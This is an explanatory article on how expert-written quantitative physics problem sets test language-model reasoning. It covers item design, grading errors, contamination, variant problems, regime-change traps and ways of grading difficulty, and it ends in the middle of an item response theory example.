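# Expert-written quantitative physics problems as tests of language-model reasoning, and how the problems are validated

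## What is a quantitative physics problem set, and what is it used to measure?

A quantitative physics problem set is a fixed collection of physics questions, each with one definite answer, that researchers give to large language models (programs such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from text and answer in text). A grading procedure compares a model's answers with the recorded ones, and the model's score is the share it gets right. Researchers call a standard test like this a benchmark. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*, reviewed 283 benchmarks and say they are mainly used to compare models and to show developers where a model is weak. People also use physics sets to judge whether a model can carry a calculation through several steps that depend on each other.

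### The parts of an item

An item is one problem in a test, together with its correct answer and any options. The stem is the part that states the situation and asks the question. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PHYSICS*, print a good example, from a set built out of the qualifying exams that physics PhD students sit. The stem describes a capacitor made of two concentric spheres with radii $a$ and $b$. One insulating material, of permittivity $\varepsilon_1$, occupies half of the space between them, and another, of permittivity $\varepsilon_2$, occupies the other half. The inner sphere carries charge $Q$ and the outer one $-Q$. The stem asks for the electric fields and then for the total capacitance $C$. The key, meaning the answer that the test's makers record as correct, is for this last part

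$$C = \frac{2\pi(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)\,ab}{b-a}.$$

The reference solution is the makers' worked derivation of the answer key. Here, each step depends on the ones before it. The derivation starts at the boundary between the two materials, where the field along the boundary must match on both sides, so the field has the same form $A/r^2$ in each half. Gauss's law, which relates the field through a closed surface to the charge inside it, then gives $A = Q/2\pi(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)$. Integrating the field from $a$ to $b$ gives the voltage. Dividing charge by voltage gives a capacitance for each half, and the two capacitances add.

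This is an open-answer item, so the model must produce the formula itself. A multiple-choice version would list the correct formula among wrong options, called distractors. An obvious distractor is the same formula with $4\pi$ in place of $2\pi$, which a solver gets by treating each material as though it filled the whole sphere. With four options, a model that picks at random scores 25% on average, which is called the chance level. The chance level for an open formula is effectively zero.

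An item is well-posed if it gives enough information to determine exactly one correct answer. The capacitor item is well-posed only because it comes with a figure. Without the figure, "one half of the region" could mean a hemisphere or an inner shell, and the two arrangements have different capacitances. A validator is a person who tests an item by solving or reviewing it, to catch gaps like this before release.

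### From a response to a score

The grader is the program or model that checks whether a response matches the answer key. In most sets, the tested model can show any amount of working, but only the final answer counts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues use a second language model as the grader. It marks each part of a problem, and the problem counts as solved only if every part is right.

A response can be marked wrong for different reasons. If the model confuses the two halves of the capacitor and derives a wrong formula, that is a model error: a wrong response to a well-posed item with a correct key. If the key were off by a factor of two, or the figure were missing, that would be a benchmark error, meaning a fault in the stem, key or reference solution. If the model wrote the right formula in a different arrangement and the grader did not recognize it as equivalent, that would be a grader error.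 Only model errors are evidence about the model. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this division in a re-examination of six physics sets by physicists, and points out that an ordinary score combines all three kinds of error.

A language model's answers also vary from run to run, so evaluators usually have it attempt each item several times. They report mean@k, the average accuracy over k attempts, or pass@k, the share of items that the model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has three items and a model makes four attempts at each. It gets the first item right every time, the second once and the third never. Five of its twelve responses are correct, so mean@4 is 41.7%. It solved two of the three items at least once, so pass@4 is 66.7%. On one real set of expert-written problems, as published, Ansari and colleagues measured GPT-5.6-Sol,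 an OpenAI model from 2026, at 47.3% by mean@4 and 55.9% by pass@4.

Pass@k needs careful interpretation on multiple-choice problems because random guessing can produce a high score. A program that picks independently at random among four options has a 68% chance ($1 - 0.75^4$) of choosing the correct answer at least once in four attempts.

### Why physics

Physics problems are useful tests because each one combines several skills and still ends in an answer a grader can check. To solve the capacitor problem, the model has to represent the field correctly (modelling), choose Gauss's law (choice of principle) and then do the algebra. If the question had given numbers, the model would also have needed to do arithmetic and handle units. The answer is one short formula, and an error at any stage usually makes it wrong. In *PRISM-PHYSICS*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025) similarly say that competition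 problems require domain knowledge, modelling, derivation and precise computation together.

Answers to mathematics problems are just as easy to check, so the case for using physics problems depends on whether they test something that mathematics problems don't. *UGPhysics* (2025) offers some evidence that they do. It tested 31 models on undergraduate problems, and those specially trained in mathematics did only slightly better than their general-purpose counterparts. Those models are now old, and the finding may not apply to current ones.

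According to *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025), mathematical arguments aim at exact statements and spell out the range in which they hold, while theoretical physics mostly proceeds by direct computation, accepts approximations, and leaves a lot unsaid. The paper's example is the coupling constant in a quantum field theory, which sets how strongly particles interact. With the usual normalization it cannot be as large as 1000, because the theory would then turn into a different one, but physicists seldom state the exact limit.

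Part of being good at physics is knowing what a problem assumes without stating it, so it makes sense to test this. Unstated assumptions also make physics problems easy to pose badly, since a convention that one physicist takes for granted may be a free choice to another. Units can complicate grading too, and *UGPhysics* lists 0.055 s and 55 ms among the pairs of equal answers that a naive grader may fail to match.

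### Where the problems come from

Many sets draw on textbooks and examinations. *UGPhysics* takes 5,520 problems from undergraduate exercise books in Chinese, translates them into English, splits chained questions into independent ones, and omits proofs and estimates because they lack a definite answer. Two unrelated sets are called PHYSICS. One is the Yale-led set of qualifying-exam problems that includes the capacitor problem; it had 1,297 problems before its makers checked them and now has 1,034. The other, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, is described in *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). It contains 8,284 problems from more than 100 textbooks, intended mostly for training models and partly for testing them. In PRISM-Physics, the reference solutions are graphs that record which formulas depend on which others.

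Sourcing problems this way takes little work and produces large sets, but it risks contamination, meaning that test problems or their solutions appear in a model's training data. The model can then repeat an answer it has already seen. Ni and colleagues list inflated scores from contamination as one of the three major problems with current benchmarks.

The alternative is to have experts write new problems. GPQA (2023), short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", has 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects. Ansari and colleagues use 230 physics questions from it, while *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) counts 182 labelled simply "physics", or 228 including related fields such as biophysics. TPBench covers mainly cosmology and high-energy theory. Its developers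 wrote almost half of its 57 problems specifically for it and took most of the others from their own course material.

Two sets focus on research problems. Pan, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *CMT-Benchmark*, asked specialists in condensed matter theory (the physics of solids and other systems of many interacting particles) for problems they would expect a strong graduate student to solve. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, gathered 71 unpublished challenges from more than 50 physicists and divided them into 190 smaller checkpoints. Each challenge took over 40 hours of expert effort on average, which largely explains why expert-written sets are so small.

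PHYBench fits neither group neatly. Physics students proposed its 500 problems, which range from high-school to Olympiad level. Ansari and colleagues group it with the textbook and examination sets because its problems are similarly difficult.

| Set | Size | Level | Answer format | Origin | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 5,520 (11,040 with translations) | Undergraduate | Seven types, one of them multiple choice | Exercise books | *UGPhysics* |
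| PHYSICS (Yale) | 1,034 | PhD qualifying exam | Open: formula, number or short text | Public exam problems | Zhao, Liu and colleagues |
| PHYSICS (Shanghai) | 8,284 (16,568 with translations) | High school to graduate | Seven types, one of them multiple choice | Over 100 textbooks | Zheng and colleagues |
| PRISM-Physics | 1,401 | Competition | Final answer, with a separate score for steps | Existing exercises and exams | Ansari and colleagues |
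| PHYBench | 500 | High school to Olympiad | Open | Physics students | Ansari and colleagues |
| GPQA | 448, in three sciences | Graduate | Multiple choice only | Domain experts | Pan and colleagues |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics part | 230 | Graduate and specialist | Short answer or multiple choice | Subject experts | Ansari and colleagues |
| TPBench | 57 | Undergraduate to research | Open: a Python function | Researchers' new problems and private coursework | Chung and colleagues |
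| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | Research | Number, formula, operator expression or multiple choice | Expert panel | Pan and colleagues |
| CritPt | 71 challenges, 190 checkpoints | Entry-level research | Open: number, formula or Python function | Over 50 physicists | Zhu and colleagues |

GPQA is the only purely multiple-choice set in the table, and such sets are uncommon elsewhere too. Of the 20 science and mathematics benchmarks that Zhao, Liu and colleagues compare, only three have no open-answer items. *ReThinker* (2026) reports that 24% of the text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam, across all subjects, are multiple choice. Some benchmark makers have made their multiple-choice questions harder to guess. Most of those in CMT-Benchmark have more than five options, and more than one can be correct. Even with five options, there are 31 possible non-empty selections, so a random guess among them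 is right about 3% of the time.

### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. Part of the variation between repetitions comes from the model. Zhu and colleagues publish one sample challenge, on detecting errors in a quantum computer. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved it in four of five runs with a code tool, and in two of five with web search added. To account for this variation, they report both average accuracy and the percentage of problems a model solves in at least four of five runs. For GPT-5 with both tools, these were 12.6% and 10.0% on the full challenges.

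A larger problem set also gives a more precise estimate of a model's accuracy. If a model would solve 30% of all problems of a certain kind, its score on a random 50 of them has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points ($\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/50}$). With 5,520 problems, the standard error is 0.6 points. Pan and colleagues report 30% for GPT-5 and 26% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. This is a difference of two problems out of 50, which is far too small to rank the two models.

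Validity is whether a test measures what people claim it measures. For physics sets, the claim is that a higher score shows better step-by-step quantitative reasoning. Reliability does not establish validity, because an error in the answer key can make the same correct answer count as wrong on every run, giving a score that is stable but misleading.

A final-answer score can overstate or understate a model's reasoning. It overstates the reasoning when the model matches the key by recall, by guessing, or through a faulty derivation whose errors happen to cancel. Zhao, Ma and colleagues object to final-answer scoring on roughly these grounds, since it doesn't assess the reasoning. The score understates the reasoning when a sound derivation earns nothing because the key is wrong or the grader misreads the answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports an incorrect or unphysical key in 16 of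 99 closely reviewed questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The effect on scores can be much larger than any sampling error. GPT-5.6-Sol scores 32.3% on CritPt as normally run, and 87.5% on the 54 challenges that Ansari and colleagues kept after experts checked them, repaired some and derived new keys.

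## What makes a physics problem test reasoning and not recall?

Every physics problem needs some recall. The capacitor problem, for example, depends on Gauss's law, and a solver who has never seen that law is unlikely to derive it along the way. A problem tests reasoning if the solver must also decide which remembered relation applies and carry the result through further steps. If one remembered formula or number is enough to give the answer, the problem tests recall.

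### The four properties TPBench asks for

Chung and colleagues wanted every problem in TPBench to be well-posed, original and automatically checkable, with an answer that a model can't reach by guessing or remembering when its reasoning is wrong. They concede that these conditions are hard to enforce strictly, and they note known shortcomings in individual problems.

One standard for a well-posed problem is that an expert who reads the solution should have no objections. If a problem fails this standard, a model can reason well and still be marked wrong. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined the problems that models failed most often in AtmosCoder-Bench, a set of 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science. One didn't specify which lifetime of an excited state to calculate,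 and another didn't specify whether the answer should be the added airflow or the total. After the wording was fixed, models solved the first in 39 of 48 attempts and the second in 36 of 48.

A problem is original if its solution is hard to find in the literature. Otherwise, a model's score may reflect what it has read. One TPBench problem resembles a published derivation of the solution for a rotating black hole. OpenAI's o3-mini gave an answer without deriving it, remarking only that it follows after a "(lengthy) calculation". A problem writer can expose this kind of recall by departing from the usual conventions. Another TPBench problem asks for a particle's anomalous magnetic moment, but its coupling to a heavy scalar particle has an extra factor of $1/\sqrt{2}$. The model gave the standard published result and missed the factor. On a supersymmetry problem, all the advanced models of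 early 2025 that Chung and colleagues tested gave the textbook rule and omitted the minus sign that the problem's convention requires.

If a program can't check the answer, a person or a language model has to judge it, and Chung and colleagues found that models often can't tell whether two long expressions are equal. They ask for a Python function instead and compare its output with the answer key's. This meant leaving out problems whose answer is a tensor, an integral or a curved space, because the same answer can take too many forms.

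Last, a problem should be hard to answer correctly through wrong reasoning. In one problem, a calculation by OpenAI's o1 contained the product $(1+\gamma_5)(1-\gamma_5)$, which is zero because the matrix $\gamma_5$ squares to one. The whole expression should therefore have been zero, which meant that an earlier step was wrong. Instead, o1 invented a rule for keeping the two factors apart and reached the correct answer, which Chung and colleagues attribute to a guess or to memory. They also rejected multiple choice because options make guessing easier.

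### Building a problem in stages

A standard exercise asks for the de Broglie wavelength (the wavelength that quantum mechanics assigns to a moving particle) of an electron that starts from rest and accelerates through 100 V. With Planck's constant $h$ and the electron's mass $m$ and charge $e$, the answer is

$$\lambda = \frac{h}{\sqrt{2meV}} = 0.123\ \text{nm}.$$

This takes one formula. It is also such a common example that a model could have memorized the number.

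The first change adds a stage that depends on this result. The electrons pass through two narrow slits whose centres are $d = 200$ nm apart and land on a screen $L = 2.00$ m away. The question asks for the distance between neighbouring bright fringes near the centre of the pattern, which is $\lambda L/d = 1.23$ mm. An error in the wavelength now makes the final answer wrong, but a solver can still find the answer by combining two familiar formulas.

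The second change is to the regime, meaning the range of conditions in which a formula holds. Raise the voltage from 100 V to 1.00 MV and leave the rest of the stem alone. The familiar formula assumes that the electron moves much more slowly than light, yet at this voltage it implies 1.98 times the speed of light. The solver has to notice the problem without a prompt and use the relativistic relation between momentum $p$ and kinetic energy $K$. With $K = 1.00$ MeV and a rest energy $mc^2$ of 0.511 MeV,

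$$pc = \sqrt{K^2 + 2K\,mc^2} = 1.42\ \text{MeV}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{hc}{pc} = 0.872\ \text{pm}, \qquad \frac{\lambda L}{d} = 8.72\ \mu\text{m}.$$

The writer then checks that a slip at any stage changes the final answer by more than the grader's tolerance:

| Slip | Final answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.72 µm | 0 |
| Uses the familiar formula | 12.3 µm | +41% |
| Leaves out the rest energy, so that $pc = K$ | 12.4 µm | +42% |
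| Takes 1.00 MeV as the total energy | 14.4 µm | +65% |
| Measures from a bright fringe to the next dark one | 4.36 µm | −50% |

All four slips give answers far outside a 5% tolerance. A different final question could have hidden them. If the problem asked for the ratio of the fringe spacings on two screens at different distances, the wavelength would cancel, and a solver with the wrong wavelength would get full credit. If it asked how many whole fringe spacings fit into 15 µm, the correct formula and the familiar one would both give 1.

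### How models handle a change of regime

Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, tested this kind of change on 72 formulas from atmospheric and environmental science. They wrote pairs of problems that differ by a single sentence, with one problem inside the range where the standard formula holds and the other outside it. For example, the warming effect of extra carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to a small increase in concentration, but for a doubling it follows a logarithm. The proportional formula would then give 5.35 W/m² instead of the correct 3.71 W/m².

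Across 16 configurations of open models, accuracy was 13 to 57 points lower outside the range where the standard formula applies. Between 32% and 69% of the wrong answers were within 2% of the value the formula gives, so a large share of the errors came from using it anyway.

Recall was part of the difficulty, though. Warning models that the standard formula doesn't hold recovered at most 8.4 points, while giving them the correct one closed most of the gap. On 17 of the formulas, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 23% with no help, 54% with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97% when given only the right one. So a regime change can test whether a model knows an obscure replacement formula. The electron item mostly avoids this, because relativistic momentum is standard undergraduate material.

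Ran, Ma and colleagues built 67 similar problems, which they call traps, by changing one condition of a solved problem so that the usual method gives a specific wrong answer. In one, the air gets warmer toward the east by 5 °C per 100 km, and the original "east wind" of 20 m/s becomes an "eastward wind". An east wind blows from the east, so the change reverses the flow, and the temperature now falls by 0.001 °C per second instead of rising. In 8 of 27 runs, the model gave the sign that was correct for the original problem.

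Stronger models fail these traps much less often. Qwen-3.5-9B without reasoning failed 36% of the traps whose original problem it had solved, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning failed 3%. The 3% may be too low, because GPT-5.5 proposed most of the traps and a trap was included only if a frontier model could solve it. Still, Ran, Zhang and colleagues report 97–99% accuracy for frontier models with reasoning on a set of 46 regime traps, so one change of regime in a textbook problem is no longer much of an obstacle for the best models.

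### Problems with a short route

Problem writers can also test reasoning without adding stages. For *PhySense* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), physicists wrote 380 problems that are quick to solve from a principle such as symmetry but slow to solve by calculation. In one, identical resistors join a 5×5 grid of points. One corner is at voltage 0, the opposite corner is at $V$, and a third corner is at $V/2$. The solver must decide which of five claims about the voltages at other points are true.

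Writing and solving an equation for each of the 22 unknown voltages is slow. It is quicker to imagine a mirror along the diagonal through the third corner. Reflection swaps the corners at 0 and $V$, which has the same effect as replacing every voltage $v$ by $V - v$. A point on the mirror line doesn't move, so $v = V - v$ and its voltage is $V/2$. This confirms three of the claims. The other two are wrong. The points one step in from the 0 and $V$ corners are at about $0.33V$ and $0.67V$, not the claimed $V/4$ and $3V/4$, which would be right if voltage rose evenly along the diagonal between those corners.

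On square-grid circuits like this one, accuracy without hints ranged from 0% for DeepSeek-R1 to 45% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Across the whole set, the reasoning models used about 8,000 to 21,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, while Xu and colleagues estimate that a physicist needs about 100 tokens. Naming the relevant principle, or telling the models not to calculate, barely changed average accuracy.

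All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their accuracies are weak evidence of how current models would perform. The design is still useful because it separates models that see the symmetry from models that correctly solve 22 equations, which get the same credit when only the final answer is scored. Only the working or its length can distinguish them, and length is a rough guide because a model may find the symmetry early and then spend thousands of tokens checking it.

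### Contamination and variants

Even a carefully written problem loses its value as a test once its solution is in the training data. Chung and colleagues therefore published only ten of their problems. They also queried OpenAI's models mostly through the API, because OpenAI adds conversations from its chat product to its training data.

Another defence is to test models on variants of a problem. A numeric variant has new inputs and a recomputed answer, while a paraphrase variant changes only the wording. One AtmosCoder-Bench problem asks for the sulphur dioxide concentration over a city, treated as a well-mixed box of air. Its numeric variant changes the city length, wind speed and emission rate, among other things, which lowers the answer from 19.75 to 18.15 µg/m³. A model that repeats the memorized 19.75 is off by 9% and fails.

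Some experimental evidence supports this logic. *Hubble* (2025) deliberately trained models on test items, including some from WinoGrande, a set of common-sense language questions. What the models learned from those items did not carry over to slightly changed versions of the questions.

A numeric variant detects a memorized answer but not a memorized method, because a model that has memorized the box formula can put in any numbers. Changing the regime is the better check for a memorized method. Variants can also end up in training data, where they are hard to detect. *DVD* (2026), which proposes a detection method, gives an example of a mathematics variant with new names, numbers, setting and narrative that seven other methods failed to flag.

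### Why two tests with variants disagree

Two studies tested models on variants of physics problems and got very different results. For *ABench-Physics*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 problems whose numbers a program can change, and released three variations of each. The 15 models and settings they tested scored 22.5 points lower on average when the numbers changed, which Zhang and colleagues took as a sign that the models rely on memorization. Ran, Ma and colleagues found almost no change in scores.

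| | ABench-Physics | AtmosCoder-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Variants | 3 for each of 100 problems | 1,730 numeric, 2,180 paraphrase |
| Credit for a problem | All variants correct | At least 3 of 5 correct |
| Tolerance | 1% | 5% |
| Final number | Written by the model | Computed by the model's Python program |
| Models | 2024–25 | Mostly 2026 |
| Change with new numbers | −19 to −28 points | −2.9 to +2.6 points, none statistically significant |

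The strongest model on the original ABench problems, o3, solved 79% of them but got full credit on only 51% of the dynamic ones, which require solving all three variations. Most of this drop could come from that requirement. If a model had an independent 79% chance on every version of every problem, it would solve all three variations only 49% of the time ($0.79^3$). Real models are more consistent than this, since they solve some problems every time, but the calculation shows that a large drop can occur without memorization.

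AtmosCoder-Bench measures this effect directly by paraphrasing problems without changing their numbers. Qwen-3.5-9B without reasoning solved at least three of five paraphrases for 69.0% of the problems, but all five for only 48.4%, a drop of 21 points. For GPT-5.5 with reasoning, the drop was 3 points (96.8% to 93.8%).

So a model's strength matters, at least through its consistency. Its age alone doesn't explain the result, because Qwen-2.5-72B, a 2024 model and the weakest in AtmosCoder-Bench, scored 43.1% on the original problems and 44.5% on their numeric variants. Arithmetic may also contribute, since the new inputs tend to be awkward numbers (in the city problem, a wind of 4 m/s becomes 3.205 m/s). This doesn't affect a Python program, but it can push a written calculation outside a 1% tolerance.

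The ABench-Physics result is therefore weak evidence of memorization. A fairer comparison would give each model the original problem three times and require three correct answers. The AtmosCoder-Bench result is better controlled, but it could still miss a familiarity advantage of less than about two points. Ran, Ma and colleagues also checked whether wrong answers to numeric variants matched the answer to the original problem. Only 1.7% of them did, but for 12 of the 346 problems with numeric variants, at least two models gave the original answer, and for one of those problems twelve models did.

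### Using language models to write variants

Changing a problem's setting while keeping its physics is harder to automate than changing its numbers, and a language model is a natural choice for the task. Physics teachers call problems that look different but need the same concepts isomorphic problems. Wu and Ismaili (2026), in *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models*, gave a system of OpenAI models 13 multiple-choice questions from an introductory mechanics course. The system produced 247 new questions in 20 runs, one of which failed. The two researchers rated the questions independently and then settled their disagreements.

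| Property of the new question | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Keeps the original physics | 95% |
| Free of physics errors | 94% |
| Fully specified and solvable as written | 89% |
| Uses a different scenario | 69% |
| Keeps the logic of the distractors | 59% |

Conceptual questions were the least reliable, with 76% solvable as written. In one faulty numerical question, a signal is at $4\hat{\imath} + 7\hat{\jmath}$ megametres from a base, and the solver must choose the correct statement about the distance. The distance is $\sqrt{65} \approx 8.06$ megametres, and one option is 8. The system's answer key gave "none of the above" because 8.06 is not exactly 8, but Wu and Ismaili count 8 as correct. The original question used both vector components as distractors, and the new one kept only one.

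An 11% error rate is too high for an unreviewed test, though it may be acceptable for homework that a teacher checks. If each variant had an 11% chance of being unsolvable and a problem earned credit only when all three variants were solved, a perfect solver would score about 70% ($0.89^3$), and the missing 30 points would look like memorization. Ran, Ma and colleagues took more care. They recomputed each numeric answer key with code, had models from other developers check every variant, and wrote no numeric variants for 90 problems where new inputs might not give a well-posed question.

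A variant can also be sound but harder than the original. In *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI* (2026), researchers at Rice University and the University of Central Florida used 20 banks of generated problems in student exams. In 15 banks, the students' results were consistent with all the problems in the bank being equally difficult. In the other five, a student's score depended partly on which version they got.

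## How is the difficulty of a problem graded?

The researchers who tested banks of generated exam problems had enough student answers to tell that some versions were harder than others. Benchmark makers rarely have that much data, so they rely on the problem writer's judgement, the length of the solution, or how well some human solvers or a language model do on the problem. Each measures something different, so a problem can be hard by one measure and easy by another.

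### The author's label

TPBench sorts its problems into five levels that roughly follow a physicist's training: easy undergraduate, undergraduate, easy graduate, graduate and research. Problems at levels 1 to 4 could appear in homework or exams. A level-5 problem could be a nontrivial step in a published paper, although Chung and colleagues think a good graduate student could readily do most of them.

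A higher difficulty level doesn't always mean that a solver is more likely to fail. In early 2025, seven of the ten models tested did better on level 2 than on level 1. GPT-4o, for example, averaged 86% on level 2 and 75% on level 1. Level 1 has only eight problems, so one awkward problem could explain a gap of that size. Above level 2, no model did better on any level than on the one below it.

A single difficulty label also doesn't show why a problem is hard. Chung and colleagues list long algebra, a disorganized set of variables, missing context and the need to reason with diagrams as sources of difficulty. A problem can also be hard for a physicist who doesn't know that someone has solved a similar one, but easy for a language model, which may have been trained on that solution.

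Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PHYSELITE*, use a finer scale for 11,586 problems from the training materials of physics Olympiad contestants:

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A few short steps |
| 3–4 | Several principles, or a setup that takes some thought |
| 5–6 | Careful modelling and a long derivation |
| 7 | Comparable to the hardest national or international Olympiad problems |

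Each problem kept the difficulty label its original setter gave it, if there was one. Otherwise experts chose the label, using the length of the reference solution and the number of tokens a language model spent on the problem as extra guides. Because the experts' labels depend partly on these two measures, agreement with either is weak evidence that the labels are right.

To check the labels, the PhysElite team re-annotated 800 problems and found seven errors. They counted only differences of two or more levels as errors, but a one-level difference can move a problem between the three bands (Easy, Medium and Hard) they use to report model scores.

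Human scores fell steadily from the Easy band to the Hard band, but most of the 18 models did worst on Medium. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored more than 10 points higher on Hard than on Medium. Xu and colleagues attribute this to training on competition problems, which would help more with the Hard problems than with the everyday practice problems in the Medium band. That explanation is plausible, but the pattern alone doesn't establish it. The size of the drop on Medium is also uncertain because the paper's main text defines Medium as levels 4–5 and the appendix defines it as levels 3–5.

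A cheaper option is to have a language model assign the labels. For *PHYSICSARENA* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o rated 5,103 high-school problems as easy, medium or hard, and people reviewed a sample of 200. This assumes that a model can judge difficulty, but there is evidence that models judge it poorly for students. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked more than 20 models to predict the difficulty of medical, reading and SAT questions that real students had already answered. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty (1 if the orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated) averaged 0.28. It was 0.40 for GPT-4o and 0.34 for the newer GPT-5. None of the questions were physics problems, but even on SAT mathematics the average was only 0.41.

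### Counting the steps

Counting the steps in the reference solution looks more objective. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *PhysReason*, did this for 1,200 problems from college entrance exams and competitions. They had sorted the problems into four categories of 300 by the time students typically need and the theorems involved, not by the number of steps. The step counts still rose from category to category, while scores fell:

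| Category | Average steps | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3.3 | 75.1% | 50.7% |
| Easy | 5.0 | 65.1% | 33.9% |
| Medium | 8.4 | 54.8% | 22.7% |
| Hard | 15.6 | 32.0% | 11.0% |

Longer problems may be harder because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If a solver gets each step right with probability $p$, and one mistake spoils the answer, it solves an $n$-step problem with probability $p^n$. DeepSeek-R1's four scores correspond to $p$ of 92%, 92%, 93% and 93%, so a nearly constant error rate per step would be enough to produce the whole decline. GPT-4o's scores fit less well, with $p$ rising from 81% to 87%. The calculation is rough because it uses average step counts and PhysReason gives separate credit for each part of a problem.

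The number of steps can differ from the number that depend on each other. In one PhysReason problem, a ball on a string of length $L$ swings down and hits an identical ball at speed $v$, and the two stick together. The problem asks for the height from which the first ball started, the tension in the string just before the collision, and the energy lost. The solution has four steps:

1. Energy conservation gives the height, $H = v^2/2g$.
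2. Newton's second law gives the tension, $F = mg + mv^2/L$.
3. Momentum conservation gives the speed after the collision, $v/2$.
4. Comparing the kinetic energies before and after gives the loss, $mv^2/4$.

The problem has four steps, but only step 4 uses an earlier result, so the longest chain of dependent steps is two steps long. A mistake in the height doesn't affect anything else.

Step counts also don't measure the knowledge that each step requires. Zhang and colleagues count an average of 3.6 steps for the physics questions in GPQA, fewer than for the "easy" exam problems in PhysReason. GPQA's questions are at graduate level, so ranking by steps would understate the difficulty of many of them.

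The number of steps also depends on who wrote the solution. The resistor grid from PhySense can be solved with 22 equations or with a single reflection. *PhysMent* (2026), a test in which models work with a physics simulator, makes counting more consistent by defining a step as a distinct intervention in the simulator. It grades a problem as easy if the reference solution needs at most three steps, though a model may find a shorter or longer route.

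### How often people solve it

The most direct measure of a problem's difficulty for humans is the share of people who solve it. That share depends on who attempts the problem, and grading each problem separately requires many people to attempt it.

Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PHYBench*, recruited 81 physics students from Peking University, 50 of whom had won gold medals in the Chinese Physics Olympiad, and gave each student eight problems. Of the 559 valid answers to problems in the released set, 61.9% were correct, with an uncertainty of 2.1 points. The best model in the original comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 36.9%.

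This is a useful baseline for the set as a whole, but 559 answers to 500 problems is only about 1.1 per problem, and a single success or failure is very weak evidence of how hard a problem is. By comparison, more than 300 medical students had answered each medical question that Li and colleagues used. The standard error of a problem's success rate is at most 2.9 percentage points with 300 answers, but it can be as high as 16 points with ten.

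The human baseline may also be slightly too high. The same students commented on the problems' clarity and ambiguity, and Qiu and colleagues used this evaluation to cut 757 candidate problems to 500. If the students' comments also reflected which problems they had trouble solving, the remaining problems would suit them better than a fresh set.

A human baseline also depends on how the study combines answers. PhysElite reports a baseline of 48.5% from trained Olympiad contestants, but two or three students answered each problem and only the best score counted. If two students each had an independent 30% chance of solving a problem, this method would give 51%. The reported baseline is therefore closer to pass@2 or pass@3 than to one student's accuracy, and it overstates how far one student would beat a model.

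### How often models solve it

Models can attempt every problem many times at little cost. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *PhysUniBench*, used this to grade 3,304 undergraduate problems with diagrams. They had one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, attempt each candidate problem 16 times, with GPT-4o as the grader, and then did one of three things:

- If Qwen solved the problem all 16 times, they removed it.
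- If Qwen solved it in some attempts, they kept it as an open-answer problem and assigned a level from 1 to 5 by its success rate, with about a fifth of the problems at each level.
- If Qwen never solved it, they turned it into a multiple-choice problem, using Qwen's own wrong answers as distractors. They then ran another 16 attempts and graded it on the same five levels.

The difficulty levels partly predict other models' scores. GPT-5.2, which was not used to set the levels, scored 82.2% on open problems at level 1 and 42.3% at level 5. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's multiple-choice scores stayed between 24% and 30% across the levels, with no downward trend. That is close to chance, so its answers give almost no information about how hard those problems are.

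The same level also means different things in the two formats. Qwen never solved the level-1 multiple-choice problems without options, but it solved even the level-5 open problems at least once each. Sixteen attempts also give a fairly coarse estimate of Qwen's solve rate. For a problem it solves half the time, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points, so chance alone can move some problems up or down a level.

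A wrong answer key may also lower the success rate and make a problem look very hard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Qwen and GPT-4o may introduce biases specific to those models.

### Item response theory

All these success rates depend on who attempted the problems. Item response theory, a statistical method from human testing, tries to separate the difficulty of an item from the ability of the test-takers. It starts from a table of which test-takers answered which items correctly. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

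$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}.$$

Each test-taker has an ability, $\theta$, and each item has a difficulty, $b$, a discrimination, $a$, and a guessing floor, $c$. Difficulty is on the same scale as ability. Discrimination sets how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes $b$. The guessing floor is the chance that a test-taker of very low ability answers correctly, which equals the chance level if they pick at random.

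Take a four-option item with $b = 1$, $a = 1.5$ and $c = 0.25$. For a weaker model with $\theta = 0$,

$$P = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1 + e^{1.5}} = 0.387,$$

and for a stronger model with $\theta = 2$,

$$P = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1 + e^{-1.5}} = 0.863.$$

The next table compares this item with two others of the same difficulty, one with lower discrimination and one without options.

| Item | Weaker model | Stronger model | Difference |
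|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, $a = 1.5$ | 38.7% | 86.3% | 48 points |
| Four options, $a = 0.5$ | 53.3% | 71.7% | 18 points |
| Open answer, $a = 1.5$ | 18.2% | 81.8% | 64 points |

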